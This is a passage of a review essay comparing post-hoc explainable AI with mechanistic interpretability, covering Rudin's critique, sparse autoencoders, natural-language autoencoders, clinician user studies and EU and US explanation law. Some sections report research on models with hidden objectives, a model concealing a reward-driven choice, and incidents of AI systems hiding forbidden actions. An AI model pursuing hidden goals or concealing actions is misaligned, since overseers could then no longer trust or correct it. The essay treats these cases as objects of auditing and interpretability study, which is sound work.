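The best reply is that this evidence mostly concerns tables of meaningful variables, such as age and number of arrests. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) accepts Rudin's criticism of post-hoc methods but points out that nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) observes that, in practice, companies often lack the expertise to build an interpretable model for their own problem, so they choose between basic interpretable models that perform worse and ready-made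 black boxes.

Finally, Rudin argues that an explainer gives people a second model to troubleshoot. Complexity already causes mistakes without an explainer. COMPAS uses 130 or more factors, so if clerks enter 1% of them wrongly, over half the forms will contain an error. A second model is less of a burden, however, when users can check its explanations against the original model, for example by changing an input and rerunning it.

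Rudin concludes that institutions should use models that are interpretable by design. If the COMPAS score were readable, a judge could see immediately that it leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and could adjust for that. Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require organisations to report how well interpretable models perform on the same task.

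### Two meanings of "post hoc"

"Post hoc" can describe an explanation produced after training, or one that comes from a separate model that approximates the original. Nearly all mechanistic work is post hoc in the first sense, but Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong depends on the second.

Activation patching does not use a surrogate model. When Wang and colleagues patched a name mover head in GPT-2 small, they changed one activation in the original network and measured the effect on the rest of the network. Their claim that this head raises the logit of the name it attends to may be wrong, but the error would not come from a difference between a surrogate and the model.

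The whole IOI circuit is a less clear case. With the other heads ablated, it is a simpler model that only approximates the original, but all its parts come from the original.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are separate models from the ones they are used to explain, and their reconstructions can be poor substitutes for the original activations. In a series of forum comments, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated how much inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at a single layer worsened a language model's predictions. They usually became as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Adding the SAE's error back prevents this but leaves part of the computation unexplained.

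Researchers can also use an SAE only to suggest directions. If they then change the original model's activations along one of those directions, they measure an effect in the original model rather than in an approximation of it. However, SAEs with mostly random directions can pass such tests too.

Replacement models fit Rudin's definition almost exactly, since they are surrogates that imitate the original model. Even Anthropic's local version, whose output always matches the original's, may compute that output differently, as in the COMPAS case. Ameisen and colleagues' interventions in the original model are therefore better evidence than matching output, but the results were mixed.

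A written description of a latent adds another approximation, since it only roughly captures when the latent is active. Rudin's phrase "summaries of predictions" fits these descriptions well, because they omit what the model does with the latent.

### Whether mechanistic work escapes the argument

One position is that mechanistic explanations avoid this criticism because they describe the model's own parts. Cammarata, who worked with Olah on the original circuits research, makes a related argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata argues that researchers turned to SAEs because they believed that networks tangle unrelated concepts together. They then studied the SAE, a second model, and usually ignored the network itself. Cammarata thinks this belief was mistaken and that most neurons are readable as they are.

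In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) have one main function. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model were interpretable. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on the chosen thresholds. If the estimate is correct, researchers could often do without the separate model that makes SAE work vulnerable to Rudin's objection.

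Explaining a model in terms of its own parts addresses the COMPAS problem, because patching a component shows whether the model relies on it. But the explanation can still be wrong about what the component computes. Méloux and colleagues found many incompatible explanations of the same small networks, all in terms of the networks' own neurons.

Rudin's own reasoning implies a stricter position, that mechanistic work avoids her objection only where its description is complete. A complete and readable explanation would show that the model was never a black box. The explanation of the OR network is complete, but the IOI circuit isn't, because it omits the MLP blocks.

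The third position is that the case against explaining black boxes applies fully to mechanistic work. Williams and colleagues place this work on the black-box side of Rudin's division, along with other attempts to interpret models not designed to be interpretable. Madsen and colleagues count probes and pictures of what activates a neuron among the post-hoc methods that looked convincing until researchers tested them. They see a recurring cycle in which someone proposes a method and others debunk it.

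Which position is right depends on what the explanation has to establish. An explanation of part of a model can provide good support for a claim about that part, such as "this head copies names", but it can't establish claims about the whole model, such as "race plays no part in this score" or "this model has no hidden objective". Courts and safety auditors often need claims about the whole model, so Rudin's objection is strongest when the stakes are high.

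Rudin's point about accuracy applies only where a readable alternative exists. If a neural network predicts rearrests no better than three rules, there is no need to reverse engineer it, because the rules can be used instead. Writing and programming have no such alternative. An explanation is also a second thing to trust, and how much that matters depends on the tool. Patching only copies numbers from one run to another, while a transcoder is itself a large network that can go wrong.

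### The retreat from complete reverse engineering

A complete explanation would best answer Rudin's objection, but the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic no longer make it their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, explains the DeepMind team's turn from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to measurable tasks. The team now tries to solve problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well, and picks those where its skills give it an advantage.

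Anthropic announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding a network's mechanisms by breaking it into interpretable components. It now prioritises research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Full understanding has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text has been easier. Anthropic already uses tools of this kind in its production monitors, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

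Lindsey says that newer models have made this work more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more. There have also been several incidents in which AI systems attacked real targets or tried to hide forbidden actions, and people need to find out why the models acted as they did.

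Both teams still explain black boxes instead of taking Rudin's advice to use a different model. However, they now accept partial explanations and judge them by whether they help with a particular task. This is close to Oh's defence and has the same weakness when someone needs to know that an explanation leaves nothing out.

### When the translator is a neural network

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a translator that needs no labelled examples. It uses copies of the language model whose activations it translates:

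1. The original model stays fixed and supplies an activation h, the list of numbers for one token at one layer.
2. A second copy, the verbalizer, receives h in place of a word and writes a short description.
3. A third copy, cut off at the same layer, receives only the description and tries to rebuild h.

Training rewards the two copies for making the rebuilt activation close to h. Like an SAE, the system is an autoencoder, but it expresses the activation as a few paragraphs of text instead of a list of latents.

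The translator brings back Rudin's problem because people now read the output of one black box to understand another. Training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, or even readable ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first had to train the verbalizer on ordinary summaries of text. In early experiments without this step, some runs ended in garbled text even as the reconstructions improved.

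Madsen and colleagues warn about a related failure. When researchers trained an explainer jointly with a predictor, the explainer often learned to hide the prediction in the explanation, and so became part of the black box. The verbalizer and the network that reads its descriptions also learn together, so they could develop a code in which words don't have their ordinary meanings.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this and several other problems:

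| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Rebuild the activations from the descriptions | Captures 60–80% of their variance |
| Look for facts that the activation should contain | Scores improve in training, but only from 83% to 86% on one task |
| Paraphrase, reorder or translate the descriptions before rebuilding | Small losses, so little sign of a private code |
| Compare claims about the input text with the text itself | Many are false, and training doesn't reduce the share |
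| Edit a description and push the model's activations accordingly | The planned rhyme "rabbit" changes about half the time, mostly to "mouse" or "house" |
| Make test prompts more realistic | Descriptions mention testing less often or equally often in all 11 tests, though some differences are within noise |

The false claims, which matter most for a reader, usually fit the general subject. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the translator named a particular source that the passage never mentions. Claims were more often true when they were about themes rather than details, and when they recurred at several nearby tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for repeated themes. These patterns come from claims that anyone can check against the input text, and nobody knows whether the patterns hold equally well for claims about what the model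 is planning or suspects.

The editing experiments are better evidence on that point. In one, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the translator's description, rebuilt the activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's activations at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change to the activations had less effect. The edit never mentioned odd numbers, so it probably did more than promote a particular answer.

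The translator also helped researchers find a fault that nobody had planted. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The translator's descriptions mentioned the language long before the model switched to it, so researchers suspected mistakes in the training data. They found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. The faulty data was the evidence, and the translator only helped researchers decide where to look, as attribution did in Oh's diabetes example.

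The results on an auditing task are harder to interpret. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden objective, taken from the 2025 auditing exercise, was to exploit known errors in reward models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an AI auditor without access to the target's training data found this objective in 12–15% of attempts with the translator and in less than 3% without it.

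However, the translator began as a copy of the target, so its weights held knowledge of the invented study from which the target had learned about these errors. When a description mentions that study, the knowledge may come from the translator's weights rather than the activation. The description is therefore weak evidence about what the model was computing at that token, though an auditor might not mind, since the translator inherited the knowledge from the model under investigation.

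A simpler translator is less able to make things up. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which reads out concepts from a model's intermediate layers. It is based on averaged derivatives and applies a single linear map at each layer, so it can't carry out a chain of reasoning of its own. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did. It gives the reader a list of tokens to interpret, while the neural translator writes whole sentences, which makes its output more appealing but also gives readers a reason to distrust it.

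### Models built to be understood

Rudin's alternative is harder to apply to neural networks, but Rudin doesn't restrict it to tables and rules. One of Rudin's examples is a prototype network for recognising birds. It chooses a species by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as a typical sparrow's throat, and adding up the weighted similarities. These networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were based on.

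The design makes only the last steps readable, because an ordinary deep network still computes how similar two throats are. Madsen and colleagues make this criticism of interpretable designs in general. For example, some networks answer a question by running a readable sequence of modules, such as "find", "filter" and "find the largest number", but each module is a small black box that may not do what its name suggests.

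They describe three other approaches that leave the architecture free and change the training:

- Train a model so that an existing explanation method becomes faithful to it.
- Train a model so that anyone can measure how faithful an explanation is. Hase and colleagues' training on partial texts does this.
- Train a model to explain itself. Madsen and colleagues consider this dangerous without solid evidence of faithfulness, because people who judge the explanations reward convincing ones and can't see the model's reasoning.

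All three could work with large models, but they make explanations of particular outputs more trustworthy without making the network's mechanism readable.

In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the mechanism itself readable by training small transformers in which most of the weights had to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For simple tasks, they could then isolate circuits small enough for a person to follow. Making the weights sparser reduced the models' capabilities. Larger models improved the trade-off between capability and readability, but keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remained difficult. For language models, then, this method does sacrifice some capability for readability, a trade-off that Rudin considers a myth in other fields.

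Cammarata reports a case in which interpretability improved with no apparent downside. In InceptionV1, the image classifier from the first circuits research, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. With the same model size and training data, 99–100% of them became easy to interpret after architectural changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep networks learn, not to make them interpretable. These figures rest on Cammarata's own judgement of which neurons are "easy to interpret", and readable neurons are only a start towards a complete account of how the network uses them.

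Leonelli proposes keeping the black box but not letting it make the decision. In a system for deciding who qualifies for a state benefit, a language model would read the application and extract facts such as income and residency. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that link them, would then do the reasoning, and a language model would put the result into words. Experts would write the diagram beforehand, and an applicant could challenge any part of it. Leonelli hasn't yet built the system, and names the translation from text into the network's variables as its most uncertain part. If the language model misreads someone's income, the network's reasoning will still be transparent, but it will be based on the wrong figure.

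## Explanations for people and descriptions of a network

Leonelli wants people to be able to read the reasoning behind a decision about their benefits and dispute any part of it. Whether they can depends partly on what they already know and what they want to find out. Miller argues in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that most explainable AI researchers had neglected this and relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. The experts who best understand a model are badly placed to judge which explanations a layperson will find useful.

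### How people explain things to each other

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. They mostly concern everyday explanation, which deals with why a particular thing happened rather than with general laws.

Everyday explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why a thing happened usually wants to know why it happened rather than something else. The philosopher Peter Lipton called the actual event the fact and the alternative the foil. For example, "the room was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, because the heat would explain either choice equally well. People tend to ask about events that surprise them, so they often have a foil in mind even when they don't state it.

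A foil makes an explanation easier to give. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. Pointing out that the animal has six legs is enough to explain why the program labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider". Bees and flies have six legs too, so a full explanation of the label would also have to cover eyes, wings and stingers.

People also explain an event by picking one or two causes from a chain that can be very long, and various biases affect their choice. Psychological research cited by Miller suggests that people find explanations with fewer causes more believable. People are rarely satisfied with a statistical generalisation unless they also hear what causes it.

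Finally, explanations are social. The explainer has to guess what the other person already believes, and the other person can ask follow-up questions. In an imagined conversation, the sorting program tells a user that it labeled a picture as a spider because the animal has eight legs. The user then asks how the program determined that there are eight, and it highlights the legs it counted.

Miller concludes that showing someone a chain of causes does not by itself explain anything to them. Most laypeople couldn't interpret such a chain for an AI model, however well a designer presented it. This would apply to an attribution graph as much as to a table of Shapley values.

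Mechanistic researchers usually have a different standard. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to refer to real parts of the network, a test that doesn't depend on the reader. For example, if an attention head in GPT-2 small copies names, it does so even if no reader finds that fact helpful.

The two standards can conflict. Miller suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better when designers want people to trust a system or act in some beneficial way. Such an explanation would defeat the purpose of auditing a model.

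But some of the disagreement arises because the two sides want to explain different things. The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller also discusses, deny that every why-question has a hidden foil. They think people ask questions without a foil out of curiosity about how something fits into the world, and that the answer is an uninterrupted chain of causes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have a similar requirement that the causal chain have no gaps.

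### Three answers to one loan refusal

Suppose a lender scores loan applications with this network:

h1 = ReLU(income − debt)

h2 = ReLU(50 × district − income)

score = h1 − h2

Income and debt are in thousands of dollars. District is 1 for people who live in one part of town and 0 for everyone else. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 20. An applicant from the district earns 40 and owes 15. That makes h1 25, h2 10 and the score 15, so the lender refuses the loan.

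The applicant needs to know what would have changed the outcome:

| Change | h1 | h2 | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 10 | 15 | Refused |
| Owe $5,000 less | 30 | 10 | 20 | Approved |
| Earn $2,500 more | 27.5 | 7.5 | 20 | Approved |
| Live outside the district | 25 | 0 | 25 | Approved |

An answer such as "We would have approved your loan if you had owed $5,000 less" would be useful to the applicant, while a description of h1 and h2 would not. Post-hoc explainable AI can supply this kind of answer with counterfactual methods, which search for a small change to the input that would reverse the decision and only need to run the model. Input attribution is less suitable because the applicant can't work out from a score for debt how much to pay off. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that the applicant may not even be able to tell from such scores whether to raise or lower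 an input.

A regulator checking for discrimination needs to know how the model treats all applicants. Living in the district lowers the score of anyone who earns less than $50,000 by the amount their income falls below that threshold. Explanations of single decisions can easily miss this rule. For someone who earns $60,000, h2 is 0 wherever they live, so the district has no effect. The regulator could discover the rule by switching the district for many applicants and rerunning the model, if enough of them had low incomes. They could also read it directly from the weights, because h2 is the only neuron that receives the district.

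Mechanistic interpretability can therefore give the regulator a claim about every possible applicant, but only if the description of the network is complete, as it is for two neurons. For a large network, rerunning the model on many applicants provides better evidence, and a partial mechanism might help the regulator choose which applicants to include.

An engineer needs to know what to change and what else the change would affect. Here, the engineer can disconnect h2, and because h2 is off for everyone outside the district, their scores will stay the same. This is a mechanistic explanation, and neither the counterfactuals nor the input scores contain it. The engineer could also retrain the model without the district column, which requires no explanation, but the new model might learn to infer the district from other inputs.

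### Who chooses the contrast

If the lender tells the applicant only about the debt, the statement is true but hides the most objectionable part of the model, its use of the district. The lender, not the applicant, chose which factor to disclose.

Input attribution leaves the lender a similar choice. Suppose the lender explains the refusal with Shapley values, using a successful applicant who earns 50 and owes 15 as the baseline. That person scores 35 whether they live in the district or not, so the values have to account for a difference of −20 in both cases. But they divide it differently:

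| Where the successful applicant lives | Income | Debt | District |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the district | −15 | 0 | −5 |
| In the district | −20 | 0 | 0 |

Both rows are correct. In the second, the district scores zero because both people live there.

Activation patching also involves contrasts. Miller distinguishes the foil, which is a different outcome, from the counterfactual, which is a different cause. The IOI study used both. Wang and colleagues measured the gap between the logits of "Mary" and "John", so "John" was the foil. The counterfactual was the second prompt, with different names, which supplied the replacement activations. Lipton advised that a fact and its foil should have largely similar histories so that the differences stand out. Researchers follow much the same rule when they design patching prompts that change only the names.

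Saliency maps usually have a counterfactual (the baseline) but no foil, because they explain a single logit. Subtracting another class's logit before calculating the scores would make that class the foil.

Changing the foil can change which part of the same mechanism explains the output. At (1, 1), the OR network outputs h1 − h2 = 2 − 1 = 1. If someone asks why it outputs 1 rather than 2, the answer is h2, because forcing h2 to 0 gives 2. If they ask why it outputs 1 rather than 0, the answer is h1, because h2 only lowers the output.

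Circuits are therefore selective in something like Miller's sense. GPT-2 small must have some components that make it predict a name after "gave a drink to", rather than a word like "the". Both prompts in the IOI study require a name, so a component that only helps the model predict a name has much the same activation on both. Patching that component changes almost nothing, so the circuit doesn't include it. The circuit helps explain why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "John", but not why it predicts "Mary" rather than "the".

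An explanation selected using a foil can still describe the mechanism. "This head copies the name it attends to" is true or false of the network regardless of which foil led researchers to the head. Selection becomes a problem when someone drops the contrast and presents the result as everything the model does on the task. Two people can both be right if one cites h1 and the other cites h2 in answer to different questions, but this doesn't reconcile the incompatible explanations that Méloux and colleagues found for the same networks.

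In conversation, the person asking for an explanation chooses the foil, the alternative to compare with what happened, and so shows which part of the model they don't understand. But researchers studying GPT-2 small chose to contrast "Mary" with "John" because that contrast was easy to measure and vary, not because anyone was puzzled by the model's choice. Automated searches differ even more from everyday explanation because they keep the components with the largest effects, which aren't always the ones a person needs to hear about.

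### Whether the intended users benefit

Researchers have offered post-hoc explanations to loan applicants, doctors, judges and the data scientists who build models. In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use two popular tools to look for common problems in data and models, then surveyed another 197. One tool was SHAP, and the other displayed a generalised additive model, a type of model designed to be readable. The data scientists trusted both tools too much and often misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Replacing a black box with a readable model, as Rudin recommends, doesn't by itself prevent these mistakes.

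Doctors may not benefit from an explanation even when it is right. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomized trial by Jabbour and colleagues in which 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each clinician was to assess nine written cases with chest X-rays. Some cases included a prediction from a sound AI model, and others included a prediction from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw image explanations of the predictions.

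| What the clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 points |
| Sound model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations of the biased model highlighted features that a doctor should have been able to recognize as irrelevant to pneumonia, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Yet the explanations recovered only 2.3 of the lost points. That difference could be due to chance, though the 95% confidence interval (−2.7 to 7.2 points) doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. The maps apparently gave correct information about the model, and clinicians still followed its advice. A more faithful map wouldn't have solved this problem, which is the kind Miller warned about.

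A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight (15.7%) of the studies it covered as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first unaided, then with an AI prediction, and then with a SmoothGrad saliency map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction. Adding the map raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement.

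Another study randomly assigned 118 people to explanations from LIME, LRP or a counterfactual method. The counterfactual explanations did significantly better on understanding, trust and satisfaction. We would expect this if people think in contrasts, but the participants weren't medical experts. Trust is also a poor measure of success, because clinicians in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues did worst when they relied on a bad model.

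Mechanistic researchers have different users in mind. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei hopes that developers will one day be able to give a model a "brain scan" that reveals tendencies to lie or seek power, as well as weaknesses in its safeguards. They would then retrain the model and scan it again to see whether the retraining had worked. An explanation for such a developer can be long and technical. It doesn't need to persuade anyone, and it shouldn't omit a cause just because a layperson would find it confusing.

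Amodei's evidence that developers benefit is the 2025 auditing exercise, in which some of the successful teams made productive use of interpretability tools. This shows that the tools can help, but not how much. In AuditBench's more systematic comparison, internal tools helped with only some models. The investigator in that comparison was an AI agent, so AI agents may increasingly be the readers of mechanistic explanations, and what Miller learned from psychology might not apply to them.

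Psychologists' methods can also measure whether people understand a network's parts. In 2021, Judy Borowski and colleagues showed people images that strongly activate one unit of the image classifier InceptionV1, then asked which of two new photographs would activate the unit more. People chose correctly 82% of the time after seeing synthetic feature visualizations and 92% of the time after seeing ordinary photographs, which served as a simple baseline. Guessing would give 50%.

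A follow-up led by Roland Zimmermann tested causal understanding by asking people to predict which of two covered patches in a photograph would change a unit's activation more. They were right 60% of the time without a visualization and about two thirds of the time with one, and synthetic images helped hardly more than photographs. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues collected more than 130,000 responses about nine vision models and found that none of the newer models was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. These experiments are a stricter test than a researcher's own opinion of which neurons are readable, but they cover only single units and don't require participants to do anything useful with what they learn.

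User studies are still rare in machine learning research on explainability. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77% proposed a new method, and 11% included a user study. Mechanistic interpretability was a topic in 19% of the papers and input attribution in 18%. These figures are approximate, because the model's answers matched the researchers' own for 88% of the 25 answers they checked.

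Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. 70.6% had used input attribution, and they named 16 techniques in total. About three quarters said explanations had helped moderately or significantly, but 44.1% hadn't known how to check the quality of an explanation, and 23.5% had either not tested its faithfulness or assumed it. People can therefore feel helped by explanations that may be wrong, as Kaur and colleagues also found.

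Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticize methods meant to help users, and largely exempt research that studies a model's internals mainly for scientific understanding. That exemption is reasonable for the early circuits work, but it covers less of the field now that the teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic judge their work by its practical use.

### What the law requires

Only 8.8% of the people in that survey named compliance with regulations as a goal of their explanations. Yet in the European Union and the United States, someone refused credit may have a legal right to be told why.

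The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The European Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the person was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

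A complete circuit describes every step in detail, so giving the applicant one would fail this test. The court's suggestion is close to the counterfactual answer in the loan example. However, the explanation must also concern the procedure actually used, which arguably counts against a surrogate that gives plausible but wrong reasons. A circuit could help show that a short explanation is true. A company that claims the details are trade secrets must give them to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. An expert working for that authority could make better use of a circuit than the applicant could.

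*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, also lets people demand an explanation from an organisation that used a high-risk AI system to make a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk uses include judging whether individuals are creditworthy, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry association. The organisation must explain the system's role in the decision and the "main elements of the decision taken". The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

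The 2026 amendments to the Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), didn't postpone Article 86, so it took effect on the Act's general start date, 2 August 2026. But the final text from the Council of the EU (2026) postponed the rules that define high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. In its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), held while the amendments were still a proposal, the European Commission said that until those rules apply, no system counts as high-risk and Article 86 has no practical effect. The same reasoning holds for the final text, so applicants can't yet use the right.

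Under the amended Act, a system already on the market before that date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank could apparently keep using an old credit model without having to give anyone an explanation under Article 86. The data protection rules would still apply.

A circuit wouldn't satisfy Article 86 either. The article requires an explanation of the decision's "main elements", which someone has to select, and of the system's role in the decision. That role depends partly on the organisation, for example on whether a loan officer could overrule the score, which no study of the network's weights can establish. The European consumer group BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively.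 On this view, the lender in the example couldn't mention the debt but leave out the district.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require a lender to send an adverse action notice when it turns down an application. The notice must give the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell applicants that they can request them. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The official commentary on the regulation advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. It adds that a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the notice can list "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short.

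This is close to a legal demand for input attribution. For scoring systems, the commentary proposes baselines. The lender can list the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or the average of all applicants. As the loan example shows, the choice of baseline can determine whether the district appears on the list. The notice doesn't have to tell the applicant what would have changed the outcome, so a lawful notice may be less useful than the explanation Miller's account would recommend.

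Amodei writes that opacity is a legal obstacle to using AI models for mortgage decisions, because the law requires those decisions to be explainable. A US lender doesn't have to describe the model's mechanism, but the reasons in a notice must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored. Better mechanistic interpretability could help the lender check that they do. In the loan example, a lender that had read the weights of h2 would know that a notice listing only income and debt was incomplete.

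## Whether mechanistic interpretability reinvents explainable AI

Circuit researchers now use gradients much as saliency researchers did, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have scored well on random networks, much as probes once did. Some critics conclude from these similarities that mechanistic interpretability is older research under new names.

The complaint that mechanistic interpretability reinvents explainable AI usually mixes three charges, and each needs different evidence. A critic has to compare the methods to show that researchers renamed old ones, and can check citations to show that they failed to credit earlier work. The most serious charge is that researchers repeated known failures because they hadn't read about them. That requires evidence that a failure recurred and that reading the earlier literature would have prevented it.

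### Two communities studying language models

Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that by 2016, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were publishing analyses of the linguistic structure inside neural networks. Many who studied single neurons checked their findings by intervening on the network. In 2018, NLP researchers held the first BlackboxNLP, an interpretability workshop that immediately became one of the most popular at the field's conferences.

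Olah's group turned from image classifiers to language models in 2021, and the community around its work had little contact with the NLP researchers. Until mid-2023, members of this community rarely published in academic venues, and some opposed publishing there because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI. Many NLP researchers didn't know the community existed, and its members may have taken the researchers' absence from the forums for a lack of interest. Popular guides for newcomers often began their history of the subject in 2021 or 2022.

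When mechanistic interpretability researchers started publishing at conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one paper had failed to engage with about five years of work. Jacob Andreas joked about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again".

Saphra and Wiegreffe call the circuits approach crucial and novel in computer vision, where saliency maps dominated, but a direct continuation of others' work in language research. Whether mechanistic interpretability reinvents explainable AI therefore depends on which earlier field it is compared with. They add that mechanistic researchers have since abandoned their original distinction from saliency maps, because they now use gradient attribution themselves.

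### Casper's critique and the replies

Casper, a member of the AI safety community, made a detailed case in 2023 that mechanistic interpretability reinvents explainable AI. Casper had often heard people in that community advise junior researchers to start projects without spending much time reading the literature, and thought this would create blind spots. Casper had also helped write a survey of methods for interpreting the insides of neural networks. Only one of its 21 subsections was about circuits, and work from the AI safety community made up a significant part of only four.

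The main example concerned the terms "polysemantic" and "superposition." Circuit researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, and they explain this by superposition. Casper pointed out that Bengio and colleagues had studied "entangled" representations in 2012, and that a large literature on disentangling them followed. In 2016, Arora and colleagues described words with several meanings as polysemous and their embeddings as being in superposition. *Zoom In*, the opening essay of the Circuits thread, mentioned research on disentanglement but cited none of it.

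Casper also compared the search for mechanisms to program synthesis, in which software writes a program that produces a given behaviour. Researchers in that field already knew that their methods scale badly. Casper therefore expected that explaining simple tasks by hand would help little with large models.

Readers disagreed about these claims. One praised the post and offered causal scrubbing, a technique for testing explanations of a network, as another example, saying it seemed closely related to academic work on causal abstraction that the safety community had barely discussed. Another strongly objected, arguing that reframing and reinventing ideas is valuable. A third thought that "reinventing" and "renaming" were far too strong for the example of program synthesis, and that a deep understanding of small mechanisms could pay off in ways that are hard to predict.

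In the most substantial reply, a commenter remarked that academics always grumble about missing citations, and argued that two groups often work on the same topic but much more rarely do the same technical thing. The commenter said a convincing critique would name a result presented as new and the earlier paper that already contained it. Casper answered that the problem went beyond citations, because the early essays had started a line of research that caused confusion and redundant work. Casper also reported feeling confused and limited by the different terms.

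The objection about program synthesis seems right, since two fields can face the same hard problem without either copying the other. It is also fair to ask for specific cases, and some exist.

### Old and new names

The pairs below draw on Casper's post, Saphra and Wiegreffe, Zhang and colleagues, and *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (Sharkey, 2025), a forum post by a mechanistic interpretability researcher.

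| Newer term | Older work | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Polysemantic neuron (2020) | Entangled representations (2012); "mixed selectivity" of brain cells (perhaps 1998) | Most research on entanglement studies autoencoders |
| Superposition (2018) | A similar idea in neuroscience (perhaps 1997); word embeddings (2016) | Circuit researchers use it to explain polysemantic neurons |
| SAEs for language models (2022–2023) | Sparse coding (1996) | The data are a language model's activations |
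| Activation patching (2022) | Causal mediation analysis and interchange interventions (2020) | The swap is the same, but interchange interventions test an algorithm chosen in advance |
| Steering vector (2022) | Arithmetic on word embeddings (2013) | Steering changes what a model writes |
| Attribution patching (2023) | Gradient times input (2017) | The scores are for internal activations, and another prompt serves as the baseline |

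Only attribution patching comes from explainable AI in the usual sense, meaning methods that score inputs or build a second model to imitate the first. The older work in the other rows comes from NLP, neuroscience and research on how networks learn representations. So if mechanistic researchers reinvented anything, it was mostly work from those fields rather than saliency maps or SHAP.

Activation patching is the clearest example of an old operation with a new name. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that Nanda's guide credits the technique to a 2022 paper, although two groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka treat "patching" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms.

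For most of the other pairs, calling one method a renamed version of the other leaves out important differences. Zhang and colleagues argue that attribution methods for inputs, training data and components differ mainly in perspective, but that difference can be what matters most. Covering a pixel and ablating an attention head are the same operation, but only ablating the head tests whether the model relies on it.

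Mechanistic researchers have also added to the earlier ideas they adopted. NLP researchers had already described attention heads that behave in predictable ways. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the work on induction heads went further by explaining how pairs of heads interact, and it excited NLP researchers too.

### What the neglect cost

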